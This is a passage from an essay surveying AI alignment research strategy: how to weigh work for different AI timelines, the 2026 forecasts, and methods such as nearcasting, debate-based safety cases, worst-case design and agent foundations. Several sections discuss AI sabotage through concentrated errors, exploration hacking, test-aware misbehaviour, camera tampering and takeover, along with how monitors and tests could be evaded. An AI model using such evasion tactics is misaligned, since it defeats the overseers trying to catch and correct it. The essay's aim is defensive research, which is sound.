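Here p is the probability that people will face the problem. The factor n is how well aimed present work is, compared with work done when AI has nearly arrived, so this is where nearsightedness enters. The total amount of work that the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the answer is r. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

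v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted because each extra unit of work is less valuable when more total work is done. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute to estimate each ratio, and one more that his second model needs.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early AI against late AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
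| n(S)/n(L) | How well aimed present work is | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the time of need | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, an extra year of work on early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable as an extra year on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though his colleagues thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

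This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so his second model makes the opposite assumption, that the field grows exponentially and all its growth builds on what has gone before. If people have done h units of work so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by that fraction at every later date. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, the gain is about c/h whenever AI arrives. The comparison becomes

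v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

which is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Now work on late AI is half as valuable again as work on early AI.

Early AI is less probable, so the other factors must favor work on it by at least 1/0.22, or about 4.5 times, to compensate. In the direct model they favor it by 15 times, because an extra year of work on late AI adds very little to what other people will do over decades anyway. In the growth model they favor it by only 3 times, because the same year of work helps bring those people in. The growth model also omits the ratio for aim, perhaps because later researchers would choose their own targets. Including that ratio would make the result 0.99, nearly a tie.

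Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that people who work on late AI should try especially hard to attract others to the work, since most of their value comes from doing so. The models gave only weak support for doing more about early AI.

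### How much the result depends on the inputs

Each of these numbers came from at most eight people, all at the same institute, and some came from five people who did not discuss them. The direct model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest. Probably nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

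The results are proportional to the odds of early AI. If early and late AI are equally likely, the direct model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3. Work aimed at early AI is therefore worth more in the growth model if early AI is more than a third as likely as late AI, and in the direct model if it is more than a fifteenth as likely. Many people now put the odds well above a third. But they can't just put their new odds into the old formula, because the other ratios change too. Once researchers expect AI soon, more of them prepare for it, and the neglect that made early AI such a good target in 2015 begins to disappear.

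The assumption of logarithmic returns matters at least as much as the estimates. Suppose the value of extra work is proportional to 1/xᵃ, where x is the total work and Cotton-Barratt assumes a = 1. The ratio of total work then enters the direct model as 10ᵃ. With a = ½, the result drops from 3.3 to about 1.04, and with a = 0, which means no diminishing returns, it drops to 0.33. He warned in his appendix that a different rate could substantially change the conclusions, and that people with a better idea of a problem's difficulty should model it directly. For example, if somebody showed that alignment takes at least 1,000 researcher-years, and only 200 were possible before early AI arrived, extra work on early AI would be worth nothing.

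In the direct model, the sooner AI arrives, the less work people can do beforehand and the more valuable each unit of work becomes. Taken literally, this also has the absurd consequence that research for AI arriving next week would be extremely valuable relative to the probability of that happening. The model counts the total amount of work but ignores its order. A project whose steps must be done in sequence has a minimum duration, and if AI arrives sooner than that, extra work achieves nothing. The model is therefore most useful for comparing periods that are both long enough for the research in question, as twenty and seventy years may have been in 2015.

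Cotton-Barratt also approached the question without a model, by asking which mistake people are likely to make if nobody corrects them. Concrete, nearby dangers attract attention, which might lead to too much work on early AI. But people also hate looking foolish. If early AI has a 1 per cent chance of happening, then in most of the other 99 per cent of cases it will seem obvious afterwards that there was never much to fear, and few people will risk spending twenty years of their career on work that ends up looking foolish. He thought this fear was probably the stronger influence. He shared some of Hanson's worry about false alarms, but thought people could guard against them.

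### What success would be worth

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) also considers how good the future would be if the work succeeded, which Cotton-Barratt omitted. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely be responsible, and the world will look much as it does now. If it happens by the end of 2035, today's AI will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and a Chinese project might be ahead. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

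The note uses "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if a given scenario came true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. For people trying to prevent AI systems from taking over, leverage is how much they reduce the chance of a takeover, multiplied by the value of the future without one. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated that value by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on there being no takeover and on the earlier steps going well.

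| Probability (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny group doesn't gain control of nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect and bargain successfully | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
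| Product, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Mia's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The two contributors disagree by a factor of three to five about the chance of a very good future, but both put 2035 first. Power is more likely to end up with a handful of people if AI arrives in 2027, and authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence if it arrives in 2045.

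On these figures, success in 2035 is worth 29 per cent more than success in 2027 according to Mia, and 54 per cent more according to Will. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers could plausibly do this, because they can start immediately and a short timeline leaves no time to train anyone else.

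For funders working to prevent takeover, the note instead recommends concentrating on scenarios closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in two years, because new organisations and researchers take longer than that to become productive. With more time, funders can expand projects gradually, and they may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can keep under control. The effective altruism community, a source of much of this money and labour, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and nine more years of such growth would multiply its resources by between 2.4 and 7.5. The note tentatively suggests 2045 for people who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, and the note considers a takeover less likely on long timelines.

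None of this overturns Cotton-Barratt's direct model. Dividing his 3.3 by 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves 2.6 or 2.1, although his periods are so different that the calculation is only an illustration. The contributors also acknowledged that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. More seriously, their advice to researchers depends on how much risk a researcher can remove in each scenario, which they didn't estimate. They offer only a judgement of what is plausible.

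### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, where he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thought everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much and nobody has good grounds for assuming the others are wrong. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task, but even he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

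Giving a single date leaves out most of this uncertainty. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of such AI by then. Ord split the same forecast by American presidential terms and got 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for all later ones. A research group that planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would probably be planning for the wrong one.

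Ord recommended hedging, which here means preparing for early AI somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people are least ready for it. He thought governments did too little of this. But he suspected that professionals in the field had gone from hedging to betting on early AI, and so were neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as foundational research or founding a new field.

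He tested this on his own work. He believed that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5. If a late book is worthless, the delay reduces the expected value of writing one by 20 per cent, which is much less than he had once assumed. More generally, a project that takes d years is worth

V × P(T > d)

where V is its value if it finishes in time and T is the number of years until transformative AI. A delay of this kind only changes the decision when the options are close. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be the best about half the time after this correction, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He acknowledged a further point against slow projects: AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and in some cases this raises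 the value of immediate work by more than the risk of finishing late reduces the value of slow work.

Expecting AI too late may be a worse mistake than expecting it too soon. If a researcher prepares for AI in 2028 and it doesn't arrive, she still has her skills and colleagues, and Forethought observes that a research community formed around short timelines can move on to other problems. A researcher whose project ends in 2035 may have nothing to offer if AI arrives in 2028. But Ord argued that much would change during a long wait, including the leading companies, the governments and the core technology. Nine years before he wrote, large language models didn't exist. Even if researchers' skills remain useful, a technique that depends on the details of today's models could be useless by 2035.

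### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revised its forecasts three times during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long METR's measure takes to double, from about 5.5 months to about 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one.

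In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had wanted to rely less on METR's measure, since nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred to replace it with a measure of how much AI already speeds up software engineers.

Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI systems were speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of a rapid takeoff. Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had previously given a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means an AI good enough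 that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Now every member of the team expected one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he agreed with the direction of the change, but he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also reported that Paul Christiano, whose theory of change the first section described, now saw a possibility of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wanted developers to pause.

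Naam considered the whole method misleading. He argued that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

The two sets of evidence mostly concern different companies. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, while Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So both could be right about the company they describe. Comparable data on real work at Anthropic would do more to settle the argument than another extrapolation.

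In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July, before METR's estimate, Ord still gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he called "the deadline for alignment", and said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. His milestone also comes later than the AI Futures Project's. A superhuman AI researcher might lead to transformative AI within months, or other obstacles might delay transformative AI for years. Even so, the gap between the forecasts is large enough to change which projects are worth doing.

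Suppose a researcher can choose between a project that pays off within a few months and one that takes five years but would be worth three times as much. Ord, who gives an 80 per cent chance of having five years, would value the slow project at 2.4 times the quick one. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance would value it at 0.6 times the quick one. The slow project is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance above one in three. If it were worth ten times as much as the quick one, both forecasters would choose it. A short forecast therefore doesn't rule out slow research by itself, but the less time a researcher expects to have, the more valuable a slow project must be to justify choosing it. This assumes that the slow project yields nothing before it ends. If it produced a usable technique in its first year, the two forecasters would disagree much less about its value.

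Mowshowitz thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should nothing decisive happen that year. Few research projects could avoid both problems. Ord asked the field as a whole to cover a range of timelines, so one researcher can prepare for 2027 and another for 2040.

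## Choosing a path: from the needed result backwards, or from understanding forwards

A researcher who has settled how much time to plan for still has dozens of projects to choose from. Her work may be too concrete to carry over to the systems that matter, or too abstract to affect practice in time. For example, if she catalogues the neurons of a single language model, she learns about language models in general at first, but eventually learns only about that model, which its developer will soon retire. If she instead decides to develop a complete theory of algorithms before turning to AI, she may finish decades too late, even if she is right that the theory would contain the answer.

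People disagree about where these dangers begin because they expect powerful AI to work in different ways. Suppose one team has a 0.5 chance of finding a new training technique for language models, and the technique would have a 0.4 chance of carrying over to transformative AI. Another team has only a 0.1 chance of finishing a general theory of goal-directed systems in time, but the theory would have a 0.9 chance of applying. With these invented numbers, the technique has a 0.2 chance of being found and carrying over, compared with 0.09 for the theory. Someone who doubts that language models will become transformative might put the technique's chance of carrying over at 0.1, which would reduce its overall chance to 0.05, below the theory's.

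It makes sense to look for the least ambitious project that would be enough to make powerful AI safe. Choosing by talent alone is risky, because being twice as productive on an irrelevant project still achieves nothing. Many alignment researchers plan backwards, starting from the result that people finally need and working out what must come first. Some do this by imagining a developer about to use powerful AI, some by drafting the argument that such a system is safe, and others by requiring an algorithm that would survive the worst case anyone can describe. A few researchers work forwards instead, trying to clear up whatever confuses them most and expecting the uses to follow.

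### Planning for AI built soon with known methods

Some researchers practise "nearcasting". They assume that a company is about to build transformative AI with methods much like today's, ask what it would do, and look for what would go wrong. A competitor's system may cause a catastrophe if the company doesn't use its AI, but its own system may take over if it uses the AI as freely as it can. The company can give up only a limited amount of speed and profit for safety.

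Such a company would probably train a model cheaply on huge amounts of text, then train it further on the tasks the company cares about, rewarding outputs that people like. This can fail in two ways. The model may know things about the consequences of its outputs that people don't, in which case training rewards it for misleading them. Or people may judge the outputs well throughout training, but the model waits to misbehave until it is in use. Both problems have fairly obvious fixes. The company can have other AI systems help people judge the outputs, and it can stage situations in which the model seems to have a real chance to seize power. A nearcaster looks for projects that would improve on these fixes.

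A researcher might develop a technique that an AI company could use tomorrow, or one that would work however the facts turn out. She might produce a small version of a feared failure in a current model. She might also try an idea that would take a student a few months, or pursue a long shot such as interpretability, which would be extremely useful if it worked. Small versions of the failure would make the quick ideas more valuable, because researchers could test which ones fix a real case.

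In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) planned much of Google DeepMind's safety research along similar lines. They noted that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but that it was unclear whether those would be ready in time. The table lists the four assumptions behind their choice, with some evidence that would count against each.

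| Assumption | What follows for research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI abilities don't stop at the human level | People can't supervise such systems alone, so AI has to help | Abilities level off near those of the best people despite much more training |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer methods that developers can add quickly to present training | Progress stalls for years well short of that level |
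| Automated research may speed up AI progress, which speeds up automation | AI may have to do more of the safety work | Companies automate much of their research and progress barely quickens |
| Abilities rise without large jumps as computing power and research effort rise | Test methods on each generation, and leave far more capable systems for later | A small increase in effort produces a vastly more capable system |

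The last assumption matters most, because it allows DeepMind to correct its mistakes as it goes. Shah and colleagues say that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem. Their assumption is about how ability grows with effort and sets no limit on how fast it grows over time. The faster progress that METR estimated at Anthropic therefore doesn't contradict it, since METR attributed most of the acceleration to additional research by AI systems.

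*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It postpones goal drift (a change in a system's goals over time) and new risks from superintelligence. It excludes harm that a system causes by honest mistake, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should make it rare, and harm from the interaction of many people and systems when no single one is at fault. This leaves misuse and misalignment. For misalignment, the paper proposes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then treat it as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access in case the training failed.

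A researcher can be more specific and try to predict the first transformative system's components. It might be a language model with a lasting memory, a way of managing its own plans, and some ability to notice its errors. If so, goal drift becomes urgent, since a system that keeps learning after release may lose the goals it had during testing. But detailed predictions can easily be wrong. In 2023, some researchers expected programs such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly prompts a language model to work towards a goal, to become useful quickly. These programs didn't, although later systems do use memory and planning in similar ways.

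A critic can turn the realism of nearcasting against it. If a competent company would make these repairs anyway, research on them changes little, and a careless company will ignore the research. Either D or A is then low in the first section's chain of probabilities. Nearcasters can reasonably reply that some companies in between would use a better technique if it existed but won't have time to invent one. But nearcasters then need to ask whether each project beats what the company would have by default. It is also unclear how much the forecasting improves their choices. A researcher who just thought it would be nice to see inside neural networks, and then did good science, might have chosen about as well.

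The plan is also open to a moral objection, because a company could follow all of it competently and still run a risk of AI takeover that nobody would accept from another industry. Nearcasters can answer that preparing for an emergency is different from recommending one, and that the same techniques would help a company that decided to slow down. That answer is weaker if companies start treating the existence of a plan as a reason to go ahead.

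### Writing the safety case first

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one for a system that doesn't exist yet. They wrote down what a developer would have to argue and treated the steps nobody could support as research problems.

The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. Its operators then reset the data centre. The developer trains the system by debate, described in the first section, and keeps training it during use. The developer must defend four claims: that the system has learned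 to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that any system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction stays small during use, and that so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the system errs in 0.1 per cent of them, and effective sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The system takes one bad action per run on average. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in a run would be about 1 in 9 million. But a system trying to sabotage the work could concentrate its errors, making ten in every tenth run and none in the others. The average would be the same, but the chance of sabotage in a given run would be 1 in 10. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, and they require each run to be isolated so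 that errors can't add up across runs. They acknowledge that copies of one system might still coordinate without communicating.

The first claim has what they call a major gap. Training can reinforce only what a system tries. Suppose a debater knows a winning counterargument but never uses it, because it would rather people didn't learn of it. This behavior is called exploration hacking. Scores level off, and training looks finished to the developer. The missing premise is an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards by leaving some strategies untried.

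Nobody knows how to get such a guarantee, but Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches. Developers could train a second model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring. They could have a trusted model attempt the same task many times and keep the best attempt, which would give a rough lower limit on what exploration should achieve. They could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent against it. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Developers could also use interpretability, or build models that hack their exploration on purpose to test which methods catch them. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new techniques that look inside the model.

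This is much more specific than "study deception". A researcher who works on exploration guarantees doesn't have to define scheming, which is hard. She only has to show that a model isn't passing up reward on a known objective. She can also see what else must hold for her work to matter. More exploration won't help if the objective is wrong, so the guarantee is of little use without evidence that human judges reward true answers. Buhl and colleagues expect that evidence to be among the hardest parts to supply.

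The method assumes that the argument is complete, so that filling its gaps would make the system safe. If debaters met every listed condition and still misled their judges, the assumption would be false. One reason to doubt it is that Buhl and colleagues call it mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main way for training to settle on the wrong strategy. They also report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but so far not in experiments with little or no such difference.

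*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers tend to write theirs to justify a system that a company has already developed. The objection doesn't fit Buhl and colleagues very well, because they wrote their safety case years early to decide what to work on, and it became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. But they did start with a technique they favoured and ask what would make it safe, whereas an engineer who started with the hazards might have rejected the technique.

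The sketch also has a narrower limit, since it works only where a few errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues concede that this probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, but they hope the kind of system they describe could help with the research needed for those.

### Designing for the worst case

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wants an algorithm that would prevent it whatever those facts turn out to be. So he alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or one that can't compete with ordinary AI. One such story, however unlikely, is enough to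 reject the algorithm.

He gave a chain of three examples. In the first, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show if it follows a certain plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan they like best. In the story of failure, the AI finds a way to tamper with the cameras undetected. The cameras then show something nicer than any future the AI could really bring about, so people give that plan the highest rating.

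AI assistants could point out consequences that people missed, as in debate, but they can't check everything an AI has learned. Suppose the AI has learned from an enormous quantity of video to predict events outside the cameras' view, such as which code a computer is running. Learning this took far more computation than the AI can repeat when someone asks it a question, so nobody can divide the process into pieces for assistants to check. People who refuse to use the AI's model of the world fall behind competitors who use theirs, but if they do use it, the AI may again fool the cameras through events that people can't see.

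Christiano's next candidate was to search only for models of the world that a person can understand and use to predict the same videos. He imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video straight off the simulation. Facts about the people and tables that the atoms make up would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. This story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. He then replaced the atoms with a model that was simpler but still alien to people, found no contradiction, and went back to looking for a better algorithm.

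With this method, researchers look for one way an algorithm could fail, which is quicker than finding out how it usually behaves. They can use extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to work in those too. The method is also one of the few answers to the problem of abstract work that doesn't require forecasting what AI will look like.

This approach assumes that some algorithm can pass the test. Christiano put the chance of finding one at 25 to 50 per cent, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. Showing that misalignment is unavoidable in some simple situation would refute the assumption, and he would consider that a valuable result. Without that, the assumption is hard to refute, because we would expect a long series of failed proposals whether the problem is impossible or only difficult.

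Christiano's optimism came partly from an intuition that egregious misalignment is a strange thing to happen. By analogy, if opening a compressed file makes a computer record someone's keystrokes and send them to an attacker, it should have been possible to write the software so that this couldn't happen. One reader objected to calling the failure strange, since nobody can yet write down any simple scheme for building powerful AI that avoids it. Christiano agreed that the failure is in some sense the default if nobody takes extensive countermeasures, but denied that this means people can't prevent it. He seems right about that, but his intuition doesn't show that they can prevent it.

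Other critics think he rejects too much. His stories involve networks that simulate physics or deduce theorems from axioms. Real networks don't do this in such a pure form, so a method that fails only in those stories might work well in practice. He answered that he knew of no alignment method that relies on a model's thinking being messy, so one that fails on simple thinking will probably fail on complicated thinking too. He also wanted others to run experiments at the same time, because he saw perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. That is a good argument for having some researchers use the worst-case method, but it doesn't much help a developer who must choose between imperfect techniques this year.

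### Resolving confusions first

In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth thought that alignment researchers were so confused about what goal-directed agents are that nearly all the available gains would come from reducing the confusion. By confusion he meant that researchers didn't know which questions to ask, which approximations work, or what they could safely ignore. He listed questions that nobody knew how to answer in a general way, such as whether a bacterium has goals, what sort of thing human values are, and whether a given neural network contains an agent and, if so, what that agent wants.

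His procedure is to find a concept that many of these questions depend on, develop a mathematical account of it, test the account on ordinary systems such as gases and organisms, and only then apply it to AI. He chose abstraction. For example, a box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but collisions quickly destroy almost all information about where each one was going. After a short time, the volume, number of molecules and total energy contain all the useful information about how the gas will behave. This would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, so these quantities are natural in a sense that doesn't depend on the observer.

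If concepts such as "tree" or "person" are natural in a similar way, an AI that learns about the world will probably form them too, and researchers could develop a general tool for finding them in any network. Wentworth compared such a tool to a thermometer. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes his current version of the plan, in which researchers would use the tool to find a good target among an AI's own concepts and then redirect the AI's planning towards that target.

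This method also works partly backwards from the needed result. Wentworth chose abstraction because he thought that most plans with any chance of success get stuck on it. The first section's example of three routes that share a doubtful step shows why that might be a good reason. Raising the probability of the shared step from 0.3 to 0.4 brings the combined probability of success from about 0.13 to about 0.17, while adding the same 0.1 to the last part of one of the better routes brings the combined probability only to about 0.15. The argument works for abstraction if the other plans need it, which people who make those plans often dispute.

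Wentworth argues against starting with trial and error because engineers can improve something only if they can tell when it has improved. Making gliders fly farther will never get one to the moon, and he believed that existing measures of alignment were like glider range. If techniques that developers had tuned on one generation of models kept working on far more capable ones, that would be evidence against him. Researchers can more directly test his other main premise, that abstractions are natural, by training networks of different designs on data from the physical world and checking whether they represent it in the same way. The 2025 update proposes such comparisons. If the networks' representations had little in common, there would be less reason to hope for a general tool.

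The most damaging objection concerns speed. In 2021 Wentworth thought that the plan had a better than even chance of working in time, with a median of 10 to 15 years until AI reached general human ability. He called it a crucial part of his reasoning that the field would find a workable paradigm within about five years. Four years later, the update described a mathematical tool for saying which information matters at a distance, called natural latents, as a major foothold, but said that the search for the next one was "wide open". It didn't yet know how to represent that information or how to derive the laws that relate high-level quantities. One reader complained that progress looked slow beside Wentworth's statements about how close he was. (The wider record of this kind of research, known as agent foundations, belongs to the next section.)

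Wentworth had already replied that the plan doesn't have to be complete to be useful. He expected even partial understanding to be worth more than extra effort on anything else. He would change strategy when 18 to 24 months remained, because he thought he would need that long, including a margin for error, to build something from whatever people understood by then. With two years left, he would spend a few months making his algorithms for finding abstractions efficient and then apply them to interpretability. By this rule, anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should probably be switching already.

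The 2025 update views short timelines somewhat differently. It says that people would have to hand some of the work to AI, but their own understanding would still limit them, because without it they couldn't tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Wentworth therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late. This argument is a strong reason for somebody to understand alignment well, but it doesn't show that natural latents are the right thing to understand.

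Readers also doubted the plan's final step. Love and humour might be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones, and an AI's values might be spread throughout its workings, leaving no single place to insert a new goal. One defender pointed out that a person asked to plan for goals she doesn't hold can do it almost as well as for her own, which suggests that planning is separable from goals. The critic accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for fifty years, because a person edited to care about one problem in number theory would eventually ask herself why she was working on it.

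### One problem under four methods

Suppose that a developer has a model that behaves well only when it believes people are testing it. Ordinary tests would show nothing wrong.

A nearcaster would try to build tests that the model can't recognise. She controls everything the model sees and can try thousands of versions. If each staged opportunity to do harm had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing as real, 300 attempts would expose the model with a probability of about 95 per cent. But if they all shared the same giveaway, 300 attempts would be no better than one. So she would try to find out what gives the tests away, perhaps by training a small model to do harm only when the opportunity seems real and seeing which tests catch it. She would be careful about training the model being tested on the results, because this might only teach it to hide its bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues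 give a similar warning about training against monitors. Meanwhile, she would limit the model's access as though the tests had failed.

Someone who followed Buhl and colleagues would look for the claim that fails for this model, which is that its error rate stays small in use. Their solution is to remove the difference between testing and use. The developer uses debate to judge every action the model takes in use and regularly retrains the model on the results, so whenever the model believes it is being checked, it is right. This solution requires research projects to make the checking reliable, show that the model can't switch it off, and obtain the exploration guarantee. If a single bad action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would come too late. For that case, Buhl and colleagues suggest judging several candidate actions before the model takes any of them, which they admit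 would solve only part of the problem.

Christiano's method rules out catching the model with tests, because it is easy to describe a signal that no tester could fake. For example, the model might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a code-breaking problem that nobody has solved, and so pass every test anyone could run. That leaves working out from the model's internal structure how likely it is to do something catastrophic, which ARC is trying to do. As one of its researchers described the hoped-for procedure in 2026, developers would watch for structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower the estimate, without needing a single example of the bad behaviour.

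Wentworth would ask what it means for a network to believe that people are testing it. If "test" is a natural abstraction, a good enough theory would let researchers find the concept in any network and see what depends on it. Wentworth is working on that theory. Without that theory, a team that looked for the belief in today's models might find something that predicts how those models behave but fails on later ones.

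If a developer has to deploy the model within a year, the nearcaster's tests and access limits are the only measures here that it could confidently expect to have ready, and they wouldn't guarantee safety. With ten years, the worst-case project becomes much more attractive, because if it succeeded, it would also work for later models that are better at recognising tests. On either schedule, the safety case helps the developer see what the tests leave unproved.

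A researcher who can't decide between the methods might look for tools that more than one of them needs. Buhl and colleagues list ARC's work on explaining networks among the possible ways to detect exploration hacking. They also list singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of the space of possible networks affects what training finds. Wentworth considers that theory, or something like it, a probable foundation for his own work. One reader of Wentworth's update objected that the standard theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible network, while real training searches only nearby ones. If that difference matters as much as the reader thinks, it could weaken both uses of the theory.

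## Two agendas in hindsight: agent foundations and interpretability

Agent foundations and interpretability are alignment agendas old enough that people can compare the reasons for starting them with their results. Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of goal-directed reasoning, and its researchers wanted a theory ready before powerful AI existed. Interpretability researchers studied existing neural networks. Both agendas have since lost some of their early supporters, though for different reasons.

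### Why MIRI chose theory

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers and notes that MIRI later added "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title. The agenda's argument has five premises.

1. People will probably build AI far more capable than themselves, and almost any goal would give such a system reasons to gather resources and resist correction.
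2. Tests can't justify enough confidence in such a system, because it could find strategies that its designers never imagined. The designers also need a formal account of the problem they want it to solve, and of why this system will solve it.
3. An account of why the system works has to wait for a real design, but researchers can start defining the problem now.
4. Ordinary AI research may not supply the theory in time, since developers could reach superintelligence with rules of thumb that work for reasons nobody understands.
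5. People can't leave the theory to early AI systems, because they would first have to understand the task they were handing over.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the second premise with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way one line of algebra determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could do it in principle, by describing chess as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal solution can judge whether a shortcut approximates it. MIRI wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for general intelligence.

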